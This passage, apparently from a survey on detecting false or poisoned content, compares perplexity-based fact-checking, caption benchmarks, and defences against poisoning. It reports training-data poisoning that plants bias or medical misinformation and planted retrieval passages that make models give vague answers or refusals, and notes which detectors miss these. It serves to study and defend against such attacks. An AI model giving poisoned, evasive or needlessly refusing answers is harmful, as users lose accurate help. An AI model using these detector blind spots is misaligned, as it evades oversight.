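| FEVER | 50.00% | 56.69% | 73.67% |
| COVID-19, scientific | 58.72% | 73.35% | 78.23% |
| COVID-19, social and political | 77.35% | 71.97% | 72.80% |

Evidence helped most on FEVER, where the wording of a claim reveals little about its label. On the social and political claims, the method was less accurate than always answering "unsupported", but it had a higher macro F1 (59.88% against 43.62%), which gives both labels equal weight.

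Suppose a claim says that a bridge opened in 1934, when it opened in 1932. Without evidence, a model might give either year a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6, so both versions of the claim have the same perplexity. Given a passage that states the right year, the model might assign 0.8 to "1932" and 0.002 to "1934", for losses of 0.2 and 6.2. The evidence creates the difference that a detector needs, but averaging still dilutes it. In a 12-token claim, the wrong year raises the average loss by only 0.5.

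The score measures how well the evidence supports a claim, which matches the claim's truth only if the evidence is correct. A misleading passage in a document collection would lower the perplexity of false claims that repeat it. The method may also be better at finding claims that are absent from the evidence than claims that contradict it, since a contradicted claim usually shares many words with the evidence. Lee and colleagues put both kinds in the "unsupported" class and do not report accuracy separately for each.

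Negated claims show this weakness more directly. Lee and colleagues added negated versions of the scientific COVID-19 claims, such as "5g does not help covid-19 spread", and kept the evidence unchanged. With the smallest GPT-2 and two labelled claims, accuracy fell from 66.75% to 52.98%, which is close to guessing because about half of the claims are unsupported. The perplexities of a claim and its negation differed by 122 on average, so the model did react to the negation, but the true version did not reliably have the lower perplexity.

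Lee and colleagues also suggest using the score to decide which claims human fact-checkers should examine first. On both COVID-19 sets, over 80% of the top-ranked claims were unsupported, whatever cutoff they used. This is a clear improvement for the scientific claims, 59% of which are unsupported overall. For the social and political claims, the overall share is 77%, so 80% would be a small improvement.

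### False captions that only the image exposes

Some researchers deliberately make false text hard to detect by perplexity. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model must pick the true caption for an image. Each false caption changes one object, attribute or relation, such as "dark brown sofa" to "dark brown chair". If the false captions were less fluent than the true ones, a model could find the true caption without looking at the image.

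Gandhi and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2. They measured the difference with the rank-biserial correlation r, which converts to an AUROC as (1 + r)/2. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.55 for captions with a changed object or attribute, and 0.63 for captions with a changed relation. They attribute the higher value for relations to stronger rules about which prepositions fit a sentence.

The check probably makes the captions look harder to tell apart than they are. Each true caption has four false versions, and the check uses only the one whose perplexity is closest to the true caption's. It also compares the true captions as a group with the false ones as a group, so variation between images can hide a consistent difference between a caption and its altered versions. A detector that compared the versions of each caption, much as Local Perplexity Ranking compares similar questions, might do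 better. The check also excludes captions of about six to eight tokens, because one changed word can dominate their perplexity.

Models can also fail when they have the image. Gandhi and colleagues tested seven models that score how well a caption matches an image. When the caption had two objects and attributes and there were two false alternatives, the models gave the correct caption the highest score 50 to 65% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With twelve objects and attributes and twelve false alternatives, chance is 7.7%. Four of the seven models were within one percentage point of chance, and the best reached 26.6%.

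### Detectors that read the content

A detector that reads the content can also miss the corruption if it looks for the wrong thing. Chaudhari and colleagues tried several on their biased training responses:

- A toxicity classifier gave both the biased and the clean responses a score of 0%.
- A measure of sentiment towards social groups rated 32.9% of the biased responses as negative, compared with 61.4% of the clean ones.
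- HONEST, which looks for hurtful language, gave 0.008 for the biased responses and 0.006 for the clean ones.
- A 32-billion-parameter language model graded each response for bias on a scale from 1 to 10. It gave the biased responses low scores, with a distribution indistinguishable from those for clean examples of other tasks.

The first three results are unsurprising, since an advertisement is neither toxic nor hurtful. The failure of the grader is more worrying, because the grader was told to look for a wide range of biases. Chaudhari and colleagues propose giving graders specific rules for each task instead, for example that a summary of a product review must not recommend other products. A person would then inspect the examples that break a rule. They did not test this, and it would work only for biases that someone had thought to prohibit.

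Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tested three defences that examine the content of passages or answers. Self-RAG is a model trained to criticise the passages it retrieves and the answers it writes. Chain-of-Verification checks and revises the answer, and the third defence checks citations. The table gives the percentage of answers that were either vague or outright refusals:

| Questions | No defence | Self-RAG | Chain-of-Verification | Citation check |
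|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90.9 | 76.1 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| FiQA | 95.2 | 92.3 | 77.3 | 93.4 |
| HotpotQA | 86.2 | 84.7 | 65.5 | 87.0 |

Chain-of-Verification helped most, but well over half of the answers were still unhelpful. The paper's main measure counts only vague answers, which makes Self-RAG look more effective than it was. On FiQA, Self-RAG cut vague answers from 95.2% to 68.1% but raised refusals from 0% to 24.2%, so users would have been little better off. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues explain that these defences mainly target invented facts and explicit refusals, whereas a vague answer can pass for reasonable caution.

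These figures are attack success rates, so they are not directly comparable with the AUROCs for perplexity on the same collections. But they suggest that reading the content can reduce harm on Natural Questions and FiQA, where filtering out high-perplexity text would do little or nothing.

A grader given a precise description of the problem was much better at recognising vague answers. To measure the attack, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate how specific and useful each answer was. Its ratings correlated with the average ratings of four people at 0.78 to 0.83. A system could use such a grader to spot unhelpful answers, but it would still have to determine whether a planted passage caused them or the collection lacked the information.

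One can check for false medical facts by comparing a model's statements with a structured source. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from such research that developers cannot rely on benchmarks as their main sign of safety.

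To catch the harmful answers, Alber and colleagues checked answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, databases that record how things like drugs and diseases are related. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers with an F1 score of 85.7%, so about 80% of the flagged answers were harmful.

Checking answers also avoids having to search the training data for false documents, which are so rare that even a search with a low false-positive rate would flag mostly sound ones. But checking answers can compare a statement only with facts in the knowledge graph.
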